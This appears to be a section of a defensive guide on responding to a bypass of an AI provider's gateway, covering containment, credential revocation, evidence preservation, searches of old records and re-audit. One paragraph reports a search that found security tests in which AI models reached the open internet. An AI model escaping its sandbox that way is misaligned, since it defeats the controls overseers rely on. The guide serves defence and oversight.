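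### Responding to a bypass

Once staff confirm a bypass, the developer should act in this order.

1. Contain it. Close the route or suspend the credential, and use HALT only if nothing narrower will work.
2. Revoke what the intruder may hold, including credentials, ticket-signing keys and operators' accounts.
3. Preserve the records, with copies of the logs, the configuration and the program images on a system the intruder could not reach.
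4. Find the missing check, and search old records for earlier uses of the same gap.
5. Audit again before restoring the route or the permission.

The first two steps have to be quick. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers used exposed credentials in a resale service within minutes. A daily reconciliation would be too late, so the gateway should automatically suspend any credential that exceeds a set rate. Staff can restore it after phoning the customer. According to the identity company Okta, some AI providers already log affected users out and remove their stored payment cards.

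Revoking the first stolen credential is rarely enough. Mandiant found that intruders had created extra accounts, one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Help Net Security reports that in several cases the intruders turned on AI services that had been off. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. For the example gateway, staff should compare every account and setting with the last approved configuration and reverse any change they can't explain.

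Careless containment can destroy evidence. Switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's program, so it is better to disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running. Staff cannot read an enclave's memory at all, so investigators have only what the program inside it wrote to its log. This is another reason to decide before launch what the program will log.

When a partner is breached, the developer may only be able to cut the connection. After the Dragos findings, the router service OpenRouter removed the three breached providers. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of those covered by a promise not to store prompts, and notified customers who might have been affected, according to The Hacker News.

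Searching old records shows whether a bypass happened only once. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, describes a search for security tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner. Anthropic could not have found this pattern if it had deleted the transcripts.

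Finding the missing check is often easier than finding out why somebody avoided it. For the overnight jobs, engineers avoided it to gain speed. If the developer only closes the connection, the engineers may build another, so the developer should also offer the partner a faster route through the gateway, with its own specification and tickets. The new audit should then repeat the search for unlisted routes, test that the core refuses a job without a ticket, and record the repaired program's measurement so that callers can recognise it.
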